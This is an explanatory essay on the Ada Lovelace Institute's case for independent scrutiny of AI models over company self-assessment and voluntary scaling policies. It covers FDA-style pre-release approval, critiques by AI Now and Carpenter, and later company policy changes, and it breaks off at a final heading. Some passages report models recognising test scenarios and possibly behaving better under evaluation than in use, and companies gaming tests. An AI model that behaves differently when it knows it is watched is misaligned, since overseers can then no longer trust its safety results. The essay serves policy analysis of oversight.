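# The Ada Lovelace Institute on independent scrutiny and industry self-assessment of AI

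## What the Ada Lovelace Institute argues, and the terms it uses

The Ada Lovelace Institute is a British research institute that studies how data and artificial intelligence affect people and society. Since 2023 much of its work has been about who should check companies' claims that their AI models are safe. British law leaves this mostly to the companies, which choose the tests, run them and decide what to do about the results. The government's own testers see only the models that companies agree to share. The institute argues that this arrangement cannot hold companies to account, and that outsiders need legal powers to inspect models and, where necessary, keep them off the market.

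### The institute and its methods

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that pays for social research, set up the institute in early 2018 and funds it. In its *Input to the Global Digital Compact*, a submission to the United Nations, the institute lists eight founding partners. Three are learned societies: the British Academy, the Royal Society and the Royal Statistical Society. The others are the Wellcome Trust, the Alan Turing Institute, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, the philanthropic organisation Luminate, and techUK, the trade association of the British technology industry.

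In its *Strategy 2025–28* (2025) the institute describes itself as independent of government and industry, and free to choose its own subjects. This is a claim about who controls its work, so it can still have some ties to both. An industry body helped found the institute, and public money has supported some of its work, including the national survey announced in *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). The institute ran that survey with the Alan Turing Institute, in a programme funded by UKRI, the state research funder.

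The institute's evidence about AI testing comes largely from people who do the testing. For *Under the radar?* (2024), its study of how companies and others test AI models, it reviewed the research literature and interviewed 16 experts from model developers, testing firms, universities and civil society between January and April 2024. For other work it has commissioned legal analysis, polled the public and convened citizens' juries, in which a small group of people deliberates at length on a subject such as facial recognition. These methods are good for learning how an industry behaves and what people think of it, but poor for measuring how often a company's tests miss a fault.

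### Foundation models, evaluations and scaling policies

A foundation model is an AI model that can do many general tasks, and other companies build their own products on it. OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are families of foundation models. Their generality makes them difficult to test. The institute points out that a factory makes millions of identical paracetamol tablets with a known use, whereas each deployment of an AI system may differ from the last. A customer can retrain a model for a special purpose and change its behaviour in the process. Most users also reach the model through filters that block some requests and answers, so testing the model alone can give different results from testing the finished product. If hundreds of products are built on one model, they may all inherit its faults.

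An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves or what effects it has in use. The two main methods are benchmarking and red teaming. In benchmarking, testers give a model a standard set of questions and compare its score with those of other models. In red teaming, people attack the model to find its weak points. Some of the experts the institute interviewed used "evaluation" only for tests of the model itself, while others included studies of its effects on users and society. The institute uses the broader sense and includes checks at any stage, from inspecting the training data to monitoring the model after release.

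People often confuse evaluations with audits, and the interviewees did not agree on the difference. Two described evaluation as part of auditing, and two others described auditing as part of evaluation. The interviewees agreed more widely that an audit also covers how a company develops, releases and governs its models.

A scaling policy, or responsible scaling policy, is a company's published promise to add safeguards or stop if its model reaches set danger levels. A company might promise that if evaluations show its model giving real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon, it will hold the model back until stronger protections are in place. The company writes the promise, sets the danger level and judges whether the model has reached it.

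AI assurance is the business of testing, auditing and certifying AI systems for clients. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* lists algorithmic audits, red teaming and impact assessments among assurance services.

### One bias claim, four ways to check it

Suppose a company sells a foundation model that employers use to rank job applications, and announces that the model has passed a bias test. The test uses a thousand pairs of CVs. The CVs in each pair are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. The model passes if the average gap between the two scores in a pair is below a certain limit.

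In a **self-assessment**, also called first-party assessment, the company picks the CVs and the limit, and pays its own staff to run the test. Only the company sees every result, and only it can act on a bad score by repairing the model or delaying the sale. Even if the company's announcement is true, outsiders cannot tell from it whether the company ran one test or ran twenty and reported the one that went well, or how the model would have done on CVs that differed by age or ethnicity.

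In a **second-party assessment**, the company hires a testing firm. The firm may know more about discrimination than the company does and may propose a harder test, but the company pays for the work and makes the final decision on what the contract covers. The findings go to the company, which decides whether to publish them. If the firm discovers that the model marks women down, it can tell the company and press for a fix, but it usually can't do more than that, and it also wants further contracts. The term can be confusing because much of the industry calls such contractors "third-party" evaluators, as the institute itself did in 2024.

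In a **third-party audit**, an assessor independent of the company checks it against a stated standard, which sets which groups to compare and how large a gap counts as bias. The company may pay the fee, as companies pay their financial auditors, or a customer or a public fund could pay. Who pays matters less than that the company cannot change the test or withhold the result, which goes to the company and to whomever the standard names, perhaps employers or the public. The auditor can refuse a certificate but cannot make the company change the model, so a refusal harms the company only if employers insist on a certificate or a law requires one.

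A **regulator** with full powers can demand the model and the company's internal records, including those of failed runs. It chooses the test, or orders the company to run one and show how it reached the result. Taxpayers or an industry levy cover the cost. The regulator can publish what the law allows, and can order a repair, impose a fine or stop the sale.

Few British regulators could do all of this to an AI developer. In *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), the institute observed that many are equipped to examine a technology only at the point of use or sale. In the CV case, the employer would answer to the regulator, but the company that built the model and could fix it might not.

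Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, fits none of these descriptions. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like a regulator, it is publicly funded and chooses its own tests. But it is not a regulator, as the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) makes clear. It relies on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee access to new models before release. If AISI found a dangerous fault, it could warn the company and ministers, but the company would still decide whether to release the model.

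### The thesis, and what it leaves room for

*Under the radar?* argues that "evaluations alone are not sufficient for determining the safety of foundation models" or of the products that companies build from them. The institute also argues that a company free to choose its own tests is free to ignore the results. It therefore concludes that regulators need new legal powers for independent scrutiny, including the power to block a release. Independent scrutiny here means checking by a regulator or by third parties that the company does not control.

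Better science would weaken only one of these two claims. The institute is confident that effort and rigour could overcome many of the present problems with evaluations. But even with a perfect bias test, the company in the example could still sell a model that failed, unless a law prohibited it.

The institute calls evaluations a valuable part of the governance toolkit and wants funders to pay for more research on them. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* quotes its advice on evaluation methods: policymakers "should be wary about basing policy decisions on them alone". The institute likewise says governments should encourage scaling policies, but that these cannot replace regulation and external accountability. Its 2023 recommendations include support for standards and assurance alongside new law.

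*Under the radar?* ranks three official uses of evaluations by how workable they were in 2024: gathering evidence for policy came first, investigating a particular model or company second, and mandatory testing before release last. The institute does not claim that today's evaluations are ready to determine which products can enter the market. This is in some tension with its call for a power to block releases, because a regulator that blocks a product needs evidence good enough to defend the decision. Part of the institute's answer is that evaluations must be combined with codes of practice, incident reporting and monitoring after release.

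The argument covers organisations that only use AI as well as the companies that build the largest models. According to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026), the institute has warned that many such users still rely on self-assessment and voluntary disclosure.

The Institute's main publications began with *Regulating AI in the UK* in July 2023, followed by *Safe before sale* in December 2023, *Under the radar?* in July 2024, a report on the assurance profession on 10 July 2025, and *Measuring Up* in May 2026. The most recent dates from 13 July 2026, when the news service MLex covered it under the headline *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

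### Who disagrees

Some opponents think voluntary frameworks are the best tool while the science is young. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, took a similar view in early 2025, when he said Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it". Others expect a market in AI assurance to do much of the checking, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* sets out how to build one. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the government thinks the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. A third group argues that testers get better access through voluntary cooperation than they would through compulsion. They can cite CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*, which describes how AISI hired from leading laboratories, won the companies' trust and so obtained their models before release.

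### What the public told the institute

In late 2025 the institute polled a nationally representative sample of 1,928 UK adults about AI regulation, and it published the results that December. Its associate director, Imogen Parker, reported them in an opinion piece, *Great (public) expectations* (2025). Of those polled, 89% said it was important that AI is regulated independently, and 1% said it was "not at all" important. 51% said they "do not trust" large technology companies, including social media firms, to act in the public interest. A sample of this size has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

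Accounts differ on what the 89% supported. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* describes it as an independent regulator with enforcement powers, which is a stronger demand than independent regulation in general. The difference matters less because the poll also asked about specific powers. Parker reports that 82% backed mandatory safety testing, and that 89% wanted government or regulators to be able to halt the use of AI tools that turn out to cause harm.

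Respondents also considered some trade-offs. Again, 89% agreed that AI products "should not be rolled out until they are proved to be safe", even if that meant delay, and only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules. But respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and the statements included no estimate of what would be lost through delay. The results fit the institute's earlier survey of 3,513 people, in which 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023.

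The poll is good evidence of what people in Britain want, and it counts against any claim that the public is content to let companies check their own AI. It is not evidence of what works, because respondents could not say, for example, whether a regulator examining the model that ranks their job applications would find bias in it.

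## Approval before release: the proposal borrowed from the US Food and Drug Administration

A regulator that can keep a model off the market needs a procedure for deciding when to do so. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) borrows one from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines and medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Merlin Stein, then a doctoral student at Oxford, and Connor Dunlop, who led the institute's work on EU policy, wrote the paper. Others, including the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, had already called for an "FDA for AI", but hardly anyone had worked out in detail what it would involve.

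Stein and Dunlop reviewed the literature and interviewed 20 people: nine from civil society organisations, six experts in regulating medical software (including former FDA leaders), three from leading AI companies and two from firms that evaluate or audit AI. This group is better suited to explaining how the FDA works than to deciding whether to copy it. The institute acknowledges that the sample was small and that many interviewees may strongly favour the FDA model. It also did not set out to determine whether the FDA's approach is the best one for AI.

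### How the FDA approves a high-risk device

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and the class determines how much evidence the maker must produce. Class III is for devices that could cause severe harm, and includes only about 2% of medical software. The institute explains the process with an imaginary Class III product, software that finds a vein in a patient's arm and guides a robot to take blood.

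The maker approaches the FDA early, and they agree on the risk class. From then on the maker keeps a quality management system, a running record of its data, code, tests and design decisions that inspectors can read later. A new drug would next go through animal tests, but software of this kind usually does not.

Trials on people come next, and the maker is no longer free to pick a flattering test. It has to propose a protocol that sets out the method and the "endpoints", the results that will count as success. An ethics board reviews the protocol, and the trial cannot start until the FDA has approved it. In the example, the maker tests the software in 15 clinics with 50 patients each, and aims to show 98% accuracy and shorter waiting times. The maker hires a contractor to run the trial, which makes it a second-party assessment. The trial is credible mainly because the FDA has approved the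 protocol and can see the records.

FDA reviewers then examine the results. They can demand the underlying data, visit the company and, if they are still unsure, consult an advisory committee that may include patients. They then either approve the product or require more evidence from the maker. These decision points are called approval gates. A Class III product must pass one before patients try it and another before it goes on sale.

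The FDA continues to monitor a product after approval. The maker must report harmful incidents and keep software updates within a plan the FDA agreed to in advance. In the example, the FDA checks a 1% sample of patient data every six months and interviews staff and patients at a randomly chosen clinic. After a safety incident, it inspects the company's premises and reads its internal emails. It can also issue warnings, seize products, impose fines and pursue criminal prosecutions.

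At each gate, the burden of proof falls on the maker. If the evidence is inconclusive, the product stays off the market without the FDA having to show that it is dangerous. Industry therefore has an "interest in educating the FDA about the technology", a former FDA chief counsel told the institute, because a reviewer who does not understand a product is unlikely to approve it.

Congress gave the FDA these powers mostly after disasters. In 1937 the medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with an untested toxic solvent, killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to submit drugs for review before selling them. The thalidomide scandal led to a 1962 law that required companies to prove that their drugs work. The institute wants governments to act on AI before it causes a disaster.

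### A foundation model under the same rules

The institute draws five principles from the FDA's practice:

1. Regulators and auditors should check foundation models repeatedly, from the training data to the finished products, and most closely where the risk is greatest.
2. Regulators should examine the important safety evidence themselves, with help from independent third parties.
3. Regulators and outside evaluators should be independent of the industry, with secure budgets that come partly from compulsory fees on AI companies.
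4. Evaluators and civil society groups should have "structured access" to models, which means enough access to study them under controls that protect trade secrets and prevent leaks.
5. Developers should have to prove their case to a regulator before they sell a model.

Suppose a developer plans a large new model that employers will use to rank job applications and an electricity company will use to help run the grid. Under the institute's scheme, the developer notifies the regulator before it starts training. If it doesn't, the regulator could still find out in two ways. Advanced chips carry unique numbers, so a register could show who owns them, and cloud companies would have to identify customers who rent enough computing power to train such a model.

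During training, the developer documents where the training data came from, how it was filtered, what the model can do and what risks the developer foresees. The developer also tests the model and must give the regulator the results, including the bad ones. A third-party auditor then tests the model. The regulator might also ask for a sandbox trial, in which a limited group of people uses the model under supervision.

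The main approval decision comes just before the developer makes the model widely available. The developer submits all of this evidence, and the regulator decides whether the model can go on the market. In doubtful cases, the regulator would consult a committee of independent experts, consumers and industry representatives. The institute leaves open whether every foundation model should need this approval or only the most influential ones. It suggests regulators could sort models by how general they are, how many people use them and how many products depend on them.

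This first approval would be enough for most uses, but running an electricity grid is a critical use, so the electricity company would need a second approval from the energy regulator after a new risk assessment for that setting. The first approval would make the second easier to get. The hiring tool would also need its own approval if the country classed hiring as high-risk.

Once the model is in use, the developer and its customers would report incidents and near misses, and members of the public might take complaints to an AI ombudsman. A major change that the developer had not declared in advance would trigger a new audit. If the model proved harmful, the regulator could make the developer restrict, suspend or retire it. The institute lists whether recalls are feasible among its open questions. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't retrieve copies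 that other people have downloaded.

All this would be expensive. The institute says an AI regulator should have at least as much money as regulators in other fields where safety is paramount. Its British comparisons are the Civil Aviation Authority, with revenue of about £140m and more than 1,000 staff, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation, with about £90m and around 700 staff. These figures indicate the size of the regulator it has in mind, but they don't estimate what the work would cost.

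### The evidence that outside checks are better

The scheme relies on the institute's claim that self-assessments and second-party audits "have consistently proven to be lower quality" than audits by governments or accredited third parties. Of the four works it cites for this, two are about the quality of audits, one is about accountability for algorithms in government agencies, and one is about car emissions tests. All four appeared by 2020, before companies were selling foundation models on any scale.

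Bennett et al. (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, note that most US states leave vehicle emissions tests to private firms. Using 28 million tests from more than 11,000 facilities, the paper reports that facilities with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The paper compares testing facilities with one another and includes no car owners who tested their own cars, so it does not test the institute's claim that outsiders do better than self-assessment.

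If anything, the study points to a risk in using third parties. The lenient testers were outside firms applying a legal standard, and they were lenient because drivers could go elsewhere. Accredited auditors would face the same temptation if AI developers could choose among them. The institute's proposal would address part of this problem by giving regulators enough money to hire third parties themselves.

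A companion claim is that oversight finds more faults, and more serious ones, when it does not depend on industry money and expertise. One of the two works cited for this is Jamal and Sunder's *Is mandated independence necessary for audit quality?* (2011), which reports a field experiment on firms that grade baseball cards for collectors. It is an odd choice, since the paper treats the value of independence as an open question. Their related working paper, *Regulation, Competition and Independence in a Certification Society*, gives evidence against the claim. Most of the card-grading market belongs to firms that also sell other services, which an auditor might call a conflict of interest. Yet buyers pay more for strict grading, and the paper finds little evidence of a race to the bottom.

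The institute's preference for independent checks is still reasonable. A company that profits when a product passes has a motive to pass it, and the emissions data show how strong that motive can be. But "consistently proven" overstates the evidence. Bennett et al. support the narrower claim that testers are lenient with customers who can take their business elsewhere. The baseball card example suggests that testers who aren't independent can stay strict if buyers want strictness, but it doesn't show whether buyers of AI models do.

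### Limits the institute admits

The institute describes three main weaknesses in the FDA's system, one of which is cost. A multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which favours large companies and may leave a market with only a few sellers. The institute points to the European Medicines Agency, which gives small companies advice and reduced fees. The approval rate for these companies rose from 40% in 2016 to 89% in 2020, although the agency's help may not explain all of the increase.

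Another weakness is that the FDA's tests suit products with narrow uses. The FDA checks whether a device does what its maker claims, which can miss harms that come from wider inequalities. The institute gives the example of software that judged patients' medical needs by how much the health system had spent on them. Past spending did not reflect the needs of Black patients, so the software systematically misjudged those needs. Foundation models can make this kind of mistake across far more uses.

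The FDA also depends on the industry for expertise. The institute reports that about a quarter of the members of its advisory committees had conflicts of interest over a five-year period, and that the consultancy McKinsey advised the FDA on opioids while opioid companies were paying it to help sell the drugs. An AI regulator would probably find it even harder to hire experts with no ties to the AI industry. The institute recommends the European agency's rules, which bar its experts from having financial interests in the companies they oversee and make their declarations of interests public.

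Industry fees carry a similar danger. The Ada Lovelace Institute likes them because they protect a regulator's budget from political decisions. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) objects that the FDA has to submit its budgets regularly to the companies that pay the fees, which gives those companies leverage over the agency. An AI regulator could avoid this problem if a law fixed the fees and gave the companies no say in the regulator's spending of them.

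### AI Now: approve the applications

AI Now, an American research group, does not oppose regulation but objects to where the institute puts the main approval gate. It agrees that a regulator has the most power before a product goes on sale, and it takes no side on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. Sarah Myers West, who co-wrote the introduction to AI Now's report, was interviewed for *Safe before sale* and reviewed it.

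When the FDA reviews a drug, it asks whether the benefits for people with a certain disease outweigh the side effects. Both depend on what the drug is for. A regulator could review the hiring tool in the same way, by checking whether it picks good candidates and whether it marks women down. It couldn't do this for the model underneath, because it would have to identify every possible harm in advance, which AI Now thinks may be impossible. Companies that sell general-purpose models also make few specific claims about them, which leaves a regulator with little to check. For these models, AI Now would at least require developers to document the models and their training data. Beyond that, it would look to financial regulation, which has experience with risks that spread through a whole system.

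AI Now also thinks AI policy focuses too much on harm and neglects whether the products work. This criticism applies to the institute's main gate, for which the institute would require evidence of "safety and market readiness" but says little about benefits. A regulator that does not know a model's benefits cannot easily decide how much risk to accept.

*Safe before sale* replies to the first objection. "Leaving risks to downstream companies is not the solution", the institute says, because the risks may already have spread by then, and companies that build on a biased model may be unable to fix it. The institute would use the main approval stage to deal with dangers that arise in many settings, and leave the rest to sector regulators. This is a good argument against checking only applications, but AI Now does not propose that, since it also wants documentation from model developers. The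 disagreement is over whether a regulator should be able to veto the model itself. The institute says much less about the question of benefits.

### Carpenter: the conditions that make approval work

In the preliminary essay *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Daniel Carpenter (2024), a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, mentions the institute's plan as an explicit proposal for FDA-style licensing. He defines "approval regulation" as a system in which a company must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company can sell it. Later that year, in *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) set out the conditions that let this work for medicine. Regulators can tell what the product is and who makes it, know which harms to look for and how to measure them, and can see whether companies are obeying. Doctors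 and insurers help by refusing unapproved drugs.

Advanced AI meets these conditions poorly. A drug remains the same molecule after approval, but anyone with access to a model's inner workings can retrain it cheaply and change its behaviour. The regulator therefore has to decide when a modified model counts as a new product. Carpenter warns that a broad definition would give the regulator so many models to inspect that it may overlook a dangerous one, while under a narrow definition a dangerous model may never be inspected.

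A deeper problem is that the harms of AI are harder to measure than those of drugs. Doctors have long known that drugs can damage the liver, and a trial with enough patients gives a good estimate of how often this happens. The worst harms that people fear from AI have never happened, so there are no cases to count, and there may be dangers that nobody has thought of. Red teaming helps, but testers tend to look for what they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to the stress tests that US financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They add that a model may behave better in a test than it does in use.

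Enforcement is difficult too. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and harms nobody, but someone could steal an unapproved AI model and use it. Requiring approval only before sale may therefore be too late, and Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring it for the training itself. They also show that even the FDA struggles to make companies keep their promises after approval. Five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised for drugs approved in 2008. This record counts against approving AI models on thin evidence and relying on monitoring to catch the problems.

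Even so, Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation for AI. They note that the FDA's system took most of a century to develop. The 1906 drug law allowed officials to act only after a drug was on sale, and the power to block a drug before sale came three decades later. Governments might likewise begin with registration and reporting, and learn from them. But Carpenter and Ezell see a problem with this gradual approach because some disasters may be impossible to recover from. For the most catastrophic risks, they allow that strict rules may have to come first, citing Stein and Dunlop.

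The institute has at least a partial answer to most of this. The chip register and the checks by cloud companies would make secret training harder, and Carpenter and Ezell agree that regulators may be able to detect the largest training runs. Developers would declare their planned changes, and undeclared ones would trigger an audit. To deal with unknown harms, the institute would start with light approval requirements and strong transparency rules, then set firm thresholds once regulators had learned enough and agreed on standards. Carpenter and Ezell describe a similar gradual route, but the institute would give the regulator its veto from the beginning.

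The proposal is weakest in that early period, because an AI developer would have to prove that its model was safe before anyone had said what counts as proof. The maker of the blood-taking software, by contrast, knows before its trial that it needs 98% accuracy. Without such a standard, the regulator might approve nearly everything, or it might refuse a model and be unable to defend the decision. The institute's own 2024 study ranked licensing as the use for which evaluations were least ready.

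### What "safe" could mean for a model with many uses

The institute's definitions, taken from medicine, show why this is difficult. Efficacy is the probability that a technology will benefit people "in a defined population" when doctors use it for "a given medical problem". Safety is a judgement that the risk is acceptable, which also depends on the purpose. Patients will accept side effects from a cancer drug that they would not accept from a headache pill. A foundation model has no defined population or given problem. An error rate that is tolerable in a tool for drafting emails could be disastrous in one that runs an electricity grid, and the same model may power both. AI Now and Carpenter are right that no amount of testing will produce a single measure of safety for such a product.

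But some dangers depend much less on what the product is for. If a model gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon, it is dangerous whether the company sells it as a tutor or as a coding assistant. A regulator could draw up a short list of such dangers, agree on a test and a limit for each, and refuse to approve any model that exceeded a limit. The hiring tool's bias and the grid software's reliability would be assessed at the second gate, where the use is known. This fits the way the institute divides the work between the two gates, and it would give developers something definite to prove.

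Approval would also mean less than the title *Safe before sale* suggests, because the regulator could say only that it had found none of the dangers on its list.

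## Why the institute does not accept companies' own tests and scaling policies

A regulator deciding whether to approve a model would rely heavily on tests, and AI companies design and run many of those tests themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?*, by Elliot Jones, Mahi Hardalupas and William Agnew, examines how much these tests can show and what companies do with the results.

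The 16 interviewees were six academics, four employees of AI developers, four independent evaluators, a consultant and someone from a government body. Footnotes identify them as P1 to P16 and show how many the study cites for each point. It cites 13 interviewees for one point and only one for several others. The study gives two sets of dates for the interviews, but both end by April 2024, before Google DeepMind published its first scaling policy.

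### What a test result can establish

Thirteen interviewees told the institute that an evaluation can show that a model is unsafe but can't prove that it is safe. Suppose a red team spends a month trying to make a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, and fails. This shows only that the prompts it tried did not work, and a user may find a better one the following week. One academic said that listing everything that could go wrong was "an intractable problem". Aircraft are easier to test because engineers know most of the specific hazards.

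A bad result can be hard to interpret too. One benchmark for dangerous knowledge consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer security. A higher score means that a model answers more of them correctly, but it doesn't show how much more the model would help a novice build a working weapon.

Newer models add another difficulty because they can often recognise a test. In 2025 Anthropic put its model Claude Haiku 4.5 through invented scenarios that included an attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model's output often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic explained that it left the full results out of its published safety report because it did not trust them to represent the model's behaviour in real situations. This candid explanation supports what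 the 13 interviewees said.

A company can also get a good test result without making its model safer. It can train the model on the test questions, which sometimes happens by accident because training datasets are so large that developers struggle to check whether they contain the test. A company can also run only the tests it expects to pass, hire an evaluator with a reputation for leniency, or insist on deciding what the evaluator publishes. The institute cites five interviewees who worried that evaluations were easy to manipulate, and compares the problem to Volkswagen's use of software to cheat emissions tests in 11 million vehicles.

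Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests shows that a company may game a test it must pass to sell its products. For AI, the study's only direct evidence of cheating is a press report that a developer may have gamed its tests. The study finds that companies have the opportunity to cheat, but it doesn't estimate how often they do. Governments could make cheating harder by keeping some tests secret, but then the public couldn't examine them. An interviewee from an evaluation firm suggested requiring evaluators to publish their plans in advance, so that they couldn't quietly drop an unwelcome result.

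Even an honest result applies only to the version of the model the company tested. Fine-tuning, which means retraining a model on a small, specialised dataset, changes the same internal numbers that safety training adjusted, and can undo that training even when nobody intends it. A company that tests a model in March and sells a fine-tuned version in May can't assume that the March result still holds. The institute bases this on published experiments as well as interviews, so this is among its firmest findings.

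### What companies do with bad results

The institute found that worrying test results "rarely lead to significant slowing" of development or release. Interviewees did describe companies acting on tests. OpenAI delayed GPT-4 to carry out red teaming and add safeguards, and other companies have added filters or restricted who could use a model. But a developer's employee told the institute that some companies avoided running evaluations so that nobody could later hold them accountable for any flaws they found. An evaluator said many companies test without first deciding what result would be acceptable, which leaves executives to judge the results afterwards. Another developer's employee described growing pressure to release models quickly.

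These accounts are some evidence, because two of the three come from inside the industry, but they do not justify "rarely". The institute has no count of how often companies' tests revealed serious dangers, or of what the companies did next. Outsiders don't hear about bad models that companies abandon before announcing them, so the known cases may not be typical.

The evidence better supports the narrower claim that companies usually have no obligation to act. The study contrasts them with the US Federal Trade Commission, which made the pharmacy chain Rite Aid delete its racially biased facial recognition models and the data behind them, and banned it from using the technology for five years. The regulator could impose a remedy the company had not chosen, although it did so only after Rite Aid had started using the system.

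### The argument over scaling policies

Scaling policies are the industry's best answer to this finding, because they commit a company to a response before it sees its test results. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, popularised the idea.

Supporters expect a scaling policy to change decisions inside the company. A researcher who objects to a release can point to a written standard that managers have already accepted, and managers have to explain any departure from it. A published policy also shows governments which dangers the company takes seriously. Companies can compare thresholds and learn from one another's mistakes, and legislators can turn the best thresholds into law. Some interviewees hoped for a "race to the top", in which no leading developer would want to be the only one without thresholds. This is a good case for voluntary policies while the science is still new,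 since a legislature in 2024 would have struggled to write thresholds that the companies' own researchers were still working out.

If a company's scaling policy describes a danger in general terms and names no test, the company can later decide that its model does not fit the description. Interviewees made this complaint about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Competition is another problem, because a company that holds back a model may lose customers to a less careful rival. One interviewee imagined a company trying to gain market share by giving more people access to a model with dangerous biological abilities than its policy allowed. Outsiders also cannot verify whether a model crossed a threshold if the company runs the test and keeps the results private.

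One evaluator, P15, rejected the whole idea. P15 thought that companies had defined safety to suit themselves and that governments might adopt the definition without noticing.

The discussion of scaling policies in the study's first appendix cites seven of the 16 interviewees, and most of the individual points rest on one or two:

| Point about scaling policies | Interviewees cited in the appendix |
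|---|---|
| They steer development before harm occurs | P2 (evaluator) |
| They make staff and managers more accountable | P2 (evaluator) |
| They could lead to mandatory standards | P2 (evaluator), P6 (consultant) |
| They lack specific tests and red lines | P2 (evaluator), P12 (developer) |
| Competition will weaken them | P2 (evaluator) |
| Outsiders cannot tell whether a threshold was crossed | P6 (consultant) |
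| A public body should certify the auditors who check them | P16 (developer) |

P2, an evaluator, is the main source for both sides. P2 thought companies should adopt scaling policies, expected many to break them, and believed these failures would persuade governments to legislate. The call for certified auditors came from someone at a developer, so at least one person in the industry wanted outside checks. The wording sometimes suggests broader agreement than the footnotes do. In the text, "many interviewees agreed" that the real test would be a company's first decision to stop, but the footnote lists only P6. The footnotes may be incomplete, but the appendix is still better read as a set of arguments than as a survey of expert opinion, and the arguments about competition and verification do not depend on how many people made them.

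### Three uses for tests, and a problem for the approval gate

The institute ranked exploration first among the official uses of evaluations. In exploration, a government tests a new model to see what it can do, then weighs the results alongside other evidence before deciding which risks to study. A misleading result at this stage wastes some time but does not keep a product off the market.

Investigation came second. A regulator that already suspects a fault can design a test for it, and a bad result can justify a closer look at the company's data and internal processes. The interviewees did not think such results would meet the standard for legal evidence.

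Licensing came last because a wrong result does the most damage there, either keeping a useful model off the market or letting a dangerous one through. Companies also have the strongest reason to train their models for a test when a licence depends on it.

This ranking is hard to reconcile with the institute's approval gate, because if tests cannot prove safety, no number of them will meet the developer's burden of proof. The institute would add audits and supervised trials, but trials, like tests, can reveal faults without showing that none remain.

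A regulator could more easily use tests to justify refusing a model than approving one, because one clear failure, such as real help with a biological weapon, would be enough to refuse it. The company could still challenge the refusal in court, and the interviewees' doubts about legal evidence suggest that the regulator might lose. The institute partly allowed for this in its plan, which was for the government to work with industry on clearer tests and limits in the short term and to set mandatory red lines in the medium term.

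### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

Since the institute's study appeared, other researchers have examined a larger set of voluntary promises. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies on matters such as red teaming and security, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point for each question on which it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024.

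The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights (the internal numbers a thief would need to copy a model), and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, so they can't establish whether the companies broke their promises. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could keep a promise without publishing the evidence. This matters most for security, because a company may have good reason not to describe its defences. Some of the companies that scored zero also do little model development, so they have fewer model weights to protect.

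It does show that the public often could not tell either, and that the White House had not set up a system for checking. This supports the institute's objection about verification. The two studies are not entirely independent, since Rishi Bommasani, one of the paper's four authors, was among the experts the institute interviewed. But the scoring is based on public documents, not on those interviews.

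### Revised policies and the decision on Mythos

Scaling policies have a mixed record. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its policy required these protections for models above a certain danger level, and Anthropic applied them as a precaution before it had determined whether Opus 4 had reached that level. As supporters had hoped, a written threshold led a company to spend money on safeguards before the evidence was conclusive.

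Later revisions bear out the worry about competition. OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such adjustment publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause development when its safeguards were not ready, arguing that stopping alone would not help if less careful developers carried on. Google DeepMind, by contrast, broadened its policy in September 2025 to cover models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

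Anthropic argued, reasonably, that a pause by one company does little good if its competitors release equally dangerous models, and the 2024 interviewees had made a similar argument. But that is also a reason for a law that binds every company, and the change shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it would hurt its business.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release, mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company let selected organisations use it for defensive work. Anthropic gave up sales because of a danger it had found, which counts against any claim that bad results never affect a release.

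The Mythos decision does not fully meet the test in *Under the radar?*, which asked whether a scaling policy could halt the development of a dangerous model. Anthropic said its policy did not require the decision, so it is evidence of the company's judgement more than of what the policy can compel. Development also continued. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) refers to AISI's testing of a later model, Claude Mythos 5. Some of the institute's interviewees had predicted that companies would at most delay a release, and the Mythos decision is closer to that than to a halt in development.

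### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

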